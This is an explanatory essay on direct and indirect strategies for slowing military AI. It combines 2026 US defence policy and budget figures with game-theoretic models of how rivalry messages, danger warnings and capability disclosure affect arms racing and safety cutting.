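# Slowing Military AI: Direct and Indirect Strategies, and the Effects of Publicising an Arms Race

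## What slowing military AI would mean

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, from software that plans supply flights to weapons that choose their own targets. Efforts to slow all or part of it go back at least to 2013, when the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Since then, campaigners have pressed for a new treaty, governments have restricted exports of the chips that advanced AI needs, and some AI companies have for a time barred military use of their products. Many of the people involved also warn the public about an AI arms race, but they disagree about whether such warnings slow governments down or speed them up.

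### The terms

*Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines AI as digital or physical systems that can perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as perception and decision-making. Much military use of AI involves no weapon. In the 1990s the US military fielded the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which worked out how to move people and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used neural networks to pick out and classify possible targets in surveillance data. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems are more directly involved in the use of force, drawing on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to help select targets for strikes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cautions that people tend to stop calling something AI once a machine can do it reliably. Any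 limit on "military AI" would therefore have to name particular uses.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The clearest example is the automatic mode of a US Navy warship's air and missile defences, which has existed for decades and is meant for attacks that come too fast for the crew to respond. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. A drone that a soldier steers onto its target is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is software that proposes a target for an officer to approve.

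An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up arms in response to each other, faster than ordinary modernisation would explain. The usual examples are the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace found that military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 to 25, in two or more countries at once, and because of the rivalry rather than domestic politics.

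A security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm, can arise without such a surge in spending. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of poison gas. Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on them, and both armies suffered more without much advantage to either. However, Charles Glaser, another scholar of the subject, has argued that a state can sometimes gain by arming even when its rival will respond. In other cases restraint would serve it better, and much of the debate over military AI is about which case applies.

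### What exactly would go slower

A government could slow research, procurement, deployment, or the growth of autonomy, meaning how much a machine may do without a person. Research might be work on software that lets thousands of drones coordinate an attack. Procurement is buying the drones. Deployment is putting them into service, and testing is usually what slows it. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. A government can slow one of these four without necessarily slowing the others. For example, it could buy and deploy a great many drones but limit their autonomy by keeping a human pilot for every one.

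Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gave rough figures in a conversation with the podcast host Rodriguez in October 2025. He supposed that the leading American and Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months apart. He said the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and maybe more like ten. If he is right, setting a rival's laboratories back by a year would do little to its army in the near term, because the army is slow to deploy AI and has yet to adopt what the laboratories made years ago.

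### Direct and indirect strategies

A direct strategy aims to limit or block military AI programmes, or the things they need, through binding rules, denial or force. Examples include a treaty ban on a class of autonomous weapon and an embargo on chips. An indirect strategy aims to change what states expect of each other, or what suppliers and publics will accept, so that states choose to go slower. Examples include norms (shared expectations of conduct with no binding legal force), a company's refusal to sell, and the "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that Horowitz proposes. This agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that an accident is less likely to start a fight.

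Brian Tomasik made a similar distinction in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He was writing about a race between governments to build general, human-level AI, of which weapons were only a part. Alongside stronger arms control, he listed better international institutions, better verification, more trade and less nationalism. He reasoned that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which country won, there would be no point in racing.

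The division between direct and indirect strategies is a working one, and the boundary is not sharp. Verification means using inspections, sensors or records to check that a party keeps to an agreed limit. It is indirect because it changes what each side can believe about the other but restrains nobody by itself. Yet few governments would sign a binding limit on a weapon they care about without some way to check compliance, so direct limits are often possible only with verification.

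### Three kinds of publicity

Talk of an AI arms race comes in different kinds, which need not have the same effect. A rivalry message is a public claim that a rival is racing or ahead. In January 2026, for example, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the country was done "running a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", as reported by Asianet Newsable. A danger message is a public claim that racing itself is dangerous to everyone, including the winner. Peter Quaranto made this case in a 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, arguing that a winner-takes-all approach will cost enormous sums and could make conflict or calamity more likely. The open letter against autonomous weapons that AI researchers signed in 2015 is another example.

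Disclosure is the release of facts about what a state or company can do. It is easier with ships than with software, because ships can be counted, but Scharre told Rodriguez that he saw no good way, short of fighting, to learn whose swarming algorithm is better. Public displays are doubtful as disclosure for the same reason. When China used a 2025 exercise to show four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, foreign observers learned that the machines exist but not much about how well they work.

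A warning about the dangers of AI can also lead an audience to think about rivalry. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the risks of superhuman AI with cadets and staff at the US Army's academy at West Point. They agreed that the military would not try to prevent superhuman AI, since holding back would only raise the odds that a foreign power got there first. Tomasik quotes this episode alongside a friend's worry that publicising an arms race might start it sooner. Tomasik's own "gut feeling" was that speaking publicly was not too risky, because the basic idea was already in popular films and governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate before they panicked. He said he remained open to persuasion, and he offered no evidence beyond this argument.

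### Military AI in late 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) launched seven projects, among them Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. Another project gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Much of the memorandum is about deployment. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board with power to waive any testing or contracting requirement that is not in statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend). If the services met the 30-day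 target, most of the lag that Scharre described would disappear, and delays at AI laboratories would start to matter to the military.

In April the Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of this under next-generation technology and autonomy: $53.6 billion for drones, $46 billion for AI infrastructure, and $2.9 billion for other AI work. The drone figure includes $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

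These are requests that may not be funded. Most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure separate from yearly appropriations, and Breaking Defense (2026) called this a bet. By December that route appeared to have failed, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Hegseth had announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) on 30 September, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. The Pentagon wants the command running by October 2027, but support in Congress is uncertain.

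Individual projects are more practical. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed ten of them, and the Azerbaijani news agency Report summarised the review in *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026). The top priority is automatic target recognition. The Army plans to equip its next infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that would spot and track enemy drones, and Special Operations Command is developing software to let air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously.

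The public evidence on China's military AI consists mostly of plans and doctrine. The Belfer Center study traces the programme to a national AI plan of July 2017 and to 2020, when the leadership affirmed "intelligentization" as a goal in modernising the armed forces by 2035. The term means the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies. The state ties its civilian AI industry to the military under "military-civil fusion", and the law requires companies to cooperate with security agencies on request. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate battle simulations. This evidence does not show how much AI Chinese units have in service or how well it works.

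AI has had its most visible test in war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped them strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. It is less clear how autonomous the weapons themselves are. Quaranto, in the Kroc Institute essay, cites reports that both armies have used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steered most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front, and that the drones did not really cooperate. Both accounts could be right if AI guidance is in use but still the exception, which seems most likely.

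### Whether this is an arms race

In 2021, Scharre flatly rejected the idea of an AI arms race. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. His stronger argument was that military spending on AI was too low to count as an abnormal surge. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. He repeated the point in 2025 with a figure of about 1 percent, taken from Bloomberg work that was by then a couple of years old. "That's not even a priority," he said. He saw an "adoption competition", in which both sides have access to roughly equal technology and the advantage goes to whichever military works out how to use it.

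Scharre nonetheless thought that a security dilemma over speed was real, since each side might automate more just to keep up with the other, until events moved too fast for anyone to control. He also feared that believing in a race would itself lead militaries to cut corners on testing. In his memorandum, Hegseth refers to an "AI arms race" as settled fact and orders officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification, which looks much like what Scharre feared.

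Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars now serve as testing grounds. In their account, armies see what works in Ukraine and elsewhere, the methods spread, and competition speeds up. They say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge, and they call arms race dynamics "already observable". Their judgement is qualitative, based on case studies and literature rather than measures of spending, but the American budget fits it. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, justified the 2027 request by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

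The spending figures no longer clearly support Scharre either. Lines with AI in their names make up about 3.4 percent of the 2027 request, and the whole technology and autonomy section makes up about 7 percent. Neither share is strictly comparable with his 1 percent, because the categories differ. The full request is 42 percent larger than the previous year's budget, far beyond Wallace's threshold, though most of the total has nothing to do with AI. Worldwide estimates are little help. The Belfer Center study puts all military spending on AI in 2022 at $4.6 billion, less than Bloomberg found in the United States alone two years earlier.

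An "arms race" in the strict sense therefore remains unproven. It requires abnormal growth on at least two sides, each responding to the other, and the evidence so far is one side's unfunded request and another side's doctrine. Learning from someone else's war is also a different motive from responding to a rival's build-up, though planners may not separate the two in practice. A security dilemma is much easier to establish, and it is enough to make slowing down hard.

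### Four questions for any strategy

A strategy slows military AI only if it causes a delay that would not have happened anyway. Ted Greenwood, whom Tomasik quotes, concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and was able to develop while the agreement lasted.

A campaign that persuades engineers to refuse military work may slow only the United States. American companies have at times turned such work away, but Chinese companies must by law cooperate with the security services when asked.

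Slowing military AI can make a country less secure. For example, a navy that gave up the automatic mode on its missile defences would lose ships to any attack too fast for a crew to counter. But moving fast can also cause accidents and unintended escalation, and an honest estimate has to include both kinds of harm.

If a rival cheats, the consequences depend on how soon others would notice and how much the rival could gain in the meantime. Cheating would be harder to spot with AI than it was with battleships, because a warship looks the same from outside whether its automatic mode is on or off.

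## What models predict when a rival's plans are publicised

A public warning that a rival is racing may lead a government to arm in time against a real threat, or to frighten a rival that meant no harm. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) sets out a model for each case. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight and reads their offers of compromise as weakness. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility although they could settle their differences. Each makes threats to prevent war, and the threats convince the other that its fears were justified.

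The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether to warn publicly of a rival's plans. If the rival is an aggressor, a warning is useful because it prepares the public to pay for weapons and shows the rival that it will meet resistance. If the rival is merely afraid, the same warning gives it more reason to arm. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes this as a choice between carrots and sticks, in which often one works and the other makes things worse.

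Jervis thought that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions rather than about theory. Someone could accept both models and still not know whether to warn the public about Chinese military AI, because the answer depends on what Chinese leaders want. Intentions are so hard to discover that governments have sometimes asked directly, as the United States asked Stalin shortly after the Second World War.

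He judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who mean no harm assume that others know this. When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. People also notice threats more readily than restraint. American officials, for example, drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955. Today, a display of armed robots is more likely to make news than a government's decision not to start a weapons programme.

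Growing hostility does not prove that a spiral is at work. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly harsh threats in the 1930s, but in Jervis's view their aims were incompatible and the threats mostly revealed this. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions. In one type, states understand what they are doing when they arm for their own security, so correcting a false belief about the rival might not stop the spiral.

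### When racing invites racing

A simple game shows how a message can change a government's choice. Two states each decide whether to race in military AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state under two assumptions.

| Outcome | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 2 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 1 |
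| Both race | 1 | 0 |

With strategic complements, a rival's racing makes a state more willing to race. With strategic substitutes, it makes the state less willing.

In the case of complements, let p be one government's estimate of the probability that its rival will race. Holding back earns 3 if the rival also holds back and nothing if the rival races, so it is worth 3(1 − p) on average. Racing earns 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races, so it is worth 2 − p on average. Holding back is therefore better only when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. If a rivalry message raises p to 0.6, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the government races.

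The rival may have done nothing new, and both governments would still prefer that neither raced. But the rival can anticipate the first government's decision and will raise its own estimate of p. A false message that the rival is racing can therefore lead it to race.

A danger message changes the payoffs instead. Suppose it convinces the government that racing does 0.5 more harm than it had thought, and that this harm affects only the racer, as it might with unreliable weapons that endanger the army using them. Racing is now worth 1.5 − p, so holding back is better whenever p is below 0.75. The government would hold back even after the rivalry message.

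Campaigners more often warn of a danger to everyone. Suppose both sides lose 0.5 if either or both of them race. Racing is again worth 1.5 − p, but holding back is worth only 3 − 3.5p, so the threshold rises to just 0.6. Shared danger restrains a state less because holding back avoids the harm only if the rival holds back too. If the rival races, the harm comes anyway, and the state might as well have the weapons. The West Point cadets who spoke with David Chalmers reasoned in much the same way about superhuman AI. A shared harm of 8 raises the threshold to 0.9, but a state that is certain its rival will race still does better by racing.

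This result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each racer instead inflicts 0.5 on both sides, a state that joins the race suffers an extra 0.5 of harm whatever the rival does, and the threshold goes back up to 0.75. If the harm per racer is above 1, holding back is better against every rival. In this game, campaigners would do better to show that each additional racer increases the risk than to show that the risk is enormous.

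A danger message can also change p. If a government thinks its rival has heard and believed the warning, it will expect less racing, and p falls. But the message may instead remind the government of the rival's programme and raise p. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.65 while the threshold rises only to 0.6, the government races.

### When racing makes a rival back down

With substitutes, the worst outcome is for both states to race. This is usually compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If p is the probability that the rival races, holding back is worth 2 − p and racing is worth 3 − 3p, so a state races only when p is *below* 1/2. At p = 0.4, racing is worth 1.8 and holding back 1.6, so the state races. The rivalry message raises p to 0.6, where racing is worth 1.2 and holding back 1.4, so the state holds back.

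The message has slowed a military AI programme, but only on the side that believed it, so the rival may race alone. A state in this position has good reason to exaggerate its progress. A danger message also encourages restraint here, because at p = 0.4 either version of the 0.5 harm is enough to make holding back the better choice. As long as p stays the same, danger messages therefore encourage restraint in both games, while a rivalry message has opposite effects in the two.

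The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have built most of the relevant theory from three quantities: the cost of arming (c), the loss from standing unarmed against an armed rival (d), and the gain from arming alone (µ). *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) calls d fear and µ greed. If p is the probability that the rival races, the net benefit of racing is µ − c + (d − µ)p, which rises with p when fear is greater than greed and falls with p when greed is greater. Relative to the outcome in which neither state races, c is 2 in both columns of the table. Fear is 3 and greed is 1 in the complements column, and fear is 1 and greed is 3 in the substitutes column. Shared danger is a weak restraint on racing because it raises fear as well as the cost of arming.

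### Why anyone believes a known agitator

So far the government has believed the message, which is a strong assumption when the speaker has an obvious agenda. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) analyses when such a speaker can still change what states do. The leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and each knows his own cost of aggression but not the other's. Before they choose, an "extremist" from country A makes a public statement that costs him nothing. He knows how hawkish his own leader is but has no special knowledge of B's. Everyone knows whether he is a provocateur, who wants A's leader to be aggressive, or a pacifist, who wants A's leader to be peaceful. Both types would like B to be peaceful.

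With strategic complements, only the provocateur can change the outcome. A provocation makes B's leader more hawkish. The provocateur does not want that, so he provokes only when it will also turn his own leader, A's, from dove to hawk. This can happen only if A's leader would hold back in a calm situation but not against a hostile B. B's leader can work this out, so when he hears the provocation he expects A's leader to turn hawkish and does the same, unless he is a dove under all circumstances. A's leader expects this reaction and turns hawkish too. The provocation works because each leader expects the other to react to it, even though it has no direct effect on payoffs and everyone knows the provocateur's motives.

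A provocateur's silence also raises tension, because B's leader learns from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers and may be a hawk who needs no encouragement. Both leaders are therefore worse off with a provocateur around, whatever he says, even if one is a hawk who shares his aims. Neither leader can fix this alone because, as Baliga put it in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), "The tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation." A leader who ignores provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran.

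A pacifist is powerless in this game because he wants both leaders to be calm. He would send the calming message whatever his own leader was like, so B would learn nothing from it.

With strategic substitutes, the provocateur can do nothing, but the pacifist can hold what Baliga and Sjöström call a peace rally. B takes the rally as a sign that A's leader is about to back down, so B becomes more hawkish, and A's leader does back down for fear of a clash. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed unilateral disarmament during the Cold War. The rally leaves B better off and A worse off, and Baliga and Sjöström cannot say whether it is good for peace overall. Kellogg Insight quotes Baliga as saying that dovish extremists "cannot work", but this is true only of complements.

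The model fits some messages about AI rivalry better than others. It fits speeches by a well-connected advocate of a military build-up who intends them to be heard in Beijing as well as Washington. It does not really cover an intelligence warning that China is ahead, because the model's extremist has no private knowledge of country B. It also does not cover Hegseth's remark about a "wartime arms race", because he belongs to the leadership. Baliga and Sjöström suspect that provocateurs have more power when foreigners cannot tell their acts from the government's.

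In more complicated versions of the model, if a provocateur in country A is unsure of his own leader, his provocation may backfire, especially when tension is low, and turn B hawkish while A stays dovish. Adding a second provocateur, in country B, can make peace more likely, because what he says or leaves unsaid gives A's leader information about B. Some leaders of A who would have responded to a single provocateur now hold back.

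### When the rivals talk to each other

Talk between the two governments can have the opposite effect to a provocateur's. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a world in which nearly every government would prefer that neither side built new weapons, but there is a small chance that the other government would build them regardless. That chance can be enough to make an arms race certain.

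For example, suppose that fear is 3, greed is 0.1, and a government's private cost of arming is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2.5. Only the 4 percent of possible governments with a cost below 0.1 would always arm. But some governments with slightly higher costs will arm to be safe against that 4 percent, which brings the share to about 9 percent. Others will arm because of the 9 percent, and the share climbs to 14, 20 and then 28 percent. After ten rounds of this reasoning, every government arms. A large enough group that would never arm can stop the climb. If costs could be as high as 4, a quarter of possible governments would hold back even against an armed rival, and the share that arms would settle at about 9 percent.

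Suppose each government announces "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström found that these announcements can reveal information, even though every government wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to say Dove. Governments of middling toughness say Hawk, because they care most about matching what the rival does, and saying Hawk lets them predict it. If both governments say Hawk, they recognise each other as moderates and neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm.

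All the other governments say Dove. Most of them are peaceful and mean it, but a few are very tough and are lying. The middling types have separated themselves from this group, which breaks the chain of fear, so a peaceful government can trust a rival that says Dove as long as the liars are rare. The probability of a race can fall from one to almost zero.

A very tough government still cheats by saying Dove and then arming alone, at the expense of its peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to comply. They show that any talk that averts an otherwise certain race allows such cheating, because the worst offenders will never identify themselves. Talk can work in their model, but the same game has an outcome in which both sides ignore the messages and race, and another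 in which peace holds only about half the time. In *The Hobbesian Trap* they added that nobody knew how well two rivals could counter a provocateur by exchanging messages of their own.

### How well the games fit military AI

Whether military AI is a game of complements probably depends on the use. Software that plans supply flights is worth having whatever the rival does, so a message about the rival should not change the decision much. Autonomy in weapons is a better candidate because of the pressure to keep up in speed that Scharre described. Cutting short the testing of new systems is also a better candidate. A game of substitutes seems more likely where one side has no hope of keeping up, or where two automated forces would be so dangerous together that one government would rather give way.

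The two sides may respond differently to aggression. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in which Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on the Palestinians or perhaps deterred them. They also note the long disagreement during the Cold War about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. Their result about provocateurs holds when there is a little doubt about how B will respond, but not when there is a lot. If B is quite likely to back down, a provocation cannot start a spiral.

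American behaviour does not settle the question. In his January memorandum, Hegseth treats a rival's racing as a reason to race, as expected with complements, but he might have written much the same thing if he wanted the United States to race in any case. Suppose leaders believe that the first country to field advanced AI will win outright, and this raises the value of racing alone in the complements game from 2 to 3.5. Racing is then the better choice at every value of p. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk between the rivals is no use, as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge. A claim that the winner takes all could therefore do more lasting damage than a claim that the rival is racing, because reassurance about the rival's intentions can undo only the second.

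These models mostly treat a state as a single person, which Baliga and Sjöström list as a weakness of their 2004 paper. *The Hobbesian Trap* describes later work with David Lucca in which a leader who needs the typical citizen's support has extra reason both to be peaceful towards a peaceful rival and to be aggressive towards a hostile one. A dictator who can ignore the public reacts less aggressively to a growing foreign threat. If this is right, messages about rivalry have more effect in Washington than in Beijing, at least when they work through public opinion.

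The most dangerous case is a leader who loses power only if he holds back while the rival races. If staying in power is worth 1 to him, the threshold in the complements game falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so at p = 0.4 he would race even before anyone had sent a rivalry message.

None of this shows how far a real warning moves p, which experiments and surveys would have to measure. In the games, each government chooses once whether to race, whereas a real one can start slowly, watch its rival and change course. The messages concern what a state is inclined to do, and facts about what it can already do may have quite different effects. Perhaps most importantly, we cannot use the 2004 model to decide between Jervis's two pictures, because Baliga and Sjöström say they assumed the first, that wars come from mutual distrust.

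Jervis advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them proved wrong. This meant combining firmness with reassurance, and he admitted that neither governments nor academics had fully worked out how to do that. A government might try it by publicising a rival's programme and offering in the same statement to hold back if the rival does, but the rival would still have to believe the offer.

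## What models predict when capabilities are disclosed

In the best-known model of an AI race, disclosing capabilities intensifies the race. One might instead expect disclosure to calm a race, because a government that knows how strong its rival is has no need to assume the worst.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the best performance always wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

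The model has three information conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all teams.

For example, suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, and losing is as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, the risk of disaster is zero when the teams know neither capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both are public.

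A team that knows it is weak cuts safety more than one that doesn't know its own strength, because it has less chance of winning safely and so less to lose. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough that the other team can't overtake it even by abandoning safety. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but one that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which makes a disaster 90 percent likely. Three out of four pairs of teams will be less than 1 apart in capability.

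*Racing to the Precipice* also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

### Letting luck decide

It is a strong assumption that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. Their players are two states competing to build a dangerous new military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. If k is a state's performance, so that k = x − s, then the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

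P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, all competitors are equally likely to win. As m grows, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins.

A second number, η, measures enmity. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. State 1's expected payoff is therefore s₁P + (1 − η)s₂(1 − P). With η = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

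Suppose two states have equal capabilities, η is 1, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one state cuts its safety to 0.5, its performance rises by 0.3. When m = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 57 percent and its expected payoff falls to about 0.29. When m = 10, its chance of winning rises to 95 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.48, so it gains from the cut, but the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 49 percent.

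The rival now has a reason to cut its own safety. In equilibrium, two equally capable states each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), capped at 1. At m = 10 and η = 1, this level is 0.2 and a disaster is 80 percent likely. At m = 1, both states choose full safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness, m, is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows how much progress a given effort will bring. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built soon. The United States spent 0.4 percent of its GDP on the project in 1944 and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that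 it might ignite the atmosphere. However, the war also became far more intense in those years, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this example.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Discovering a wide gap makes the race safer mainly because the leader becomes more careful. With m = 10 and η = 1 again, but one state's capability exceeding the other's by 1, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.90 and the laggard about 0.11. The laggard takes more risk because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. But it wins only about 11 percent of the time, so the overall risk of disaster is about 18 percent, compared with 80 percent when the states are equal. With less enmity, the laggard would be more careful too, because it would have something to gain from the leader's safe victory.

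A government that discloses its capability before it knows its rival's therefore takes a risk, because it doesn't know the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over possible gaps, public information is safer than private information, in which each state knows only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with η at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two when m rises above 6.

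Most of the risk under public information comes from close races. When m falls, a small advantage no longer wins these races, and both states quickly become safer. Under private information, much of the risk comes from states that know they are weak and cut corners in case the rival is stronger. These states change more slowly as m falls. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, but this doesn't help policymakers much, because governments usually know something about their own programmes.

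A laggard's behaviour may also depend on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This suggests that a narrow gap is the worst one to reveal to a very hostile rival, whereas in the model with luck the worst case is having no gap.

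Emery-Xu and colleagues match their predictions to historical cases. For example, after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own satellite project. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the predictions, but they show whether governments sped up. The model predicts how much safety governments give up, and the cases provide little evidence of that.

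In the model so far, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. This assumption is doubtful for military AI, because an army that is behind will usually still field what it has. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the overall risk as well, both states cut safety further. Each state has less reason to be cautious because part of the benefit of its caution now goes to its rival. In their simulations with public information, risk was highest when the winner and loser contributed equally to it.

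### When a rival can see and respond

In all these models except Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's, a state chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what its rival does. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied a race in which each side keeps watching the other. Their paper responds to a September 2026 appeal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

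*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance their technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, may rise as that gap widens. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

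One possible equilibrium is racing, in which both firms always go at full speed. The other is pacing, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause or slow down to let it. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance together at speed g. If both are already too far beyond what is safe, waiting is not worthwhile, so they race.

The hazard rate determines which equilibrium is possible. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing than by pacing, so no lasting restraint is possible. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. With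 α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for instance, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. (When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use a constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

A firm will pace only if it expects to find out soon enough when its rival stops pacing. But AI companies often have more advanced models in-house than they have released. If a new model becomes visible only after a lag L, a firm can go at full speed for that long before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close if both race from then on.

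To see the effect, take the same numbers with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard rate of 0.9 whenever capability is above the safe level. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it immediately, 0.395 if the rival sees it after half a unit of time, and 0.41 after a full unit. Pacing is possible only if the lag is no more than about 0.61. (The units are arbitrary, so this does not translate into months.)

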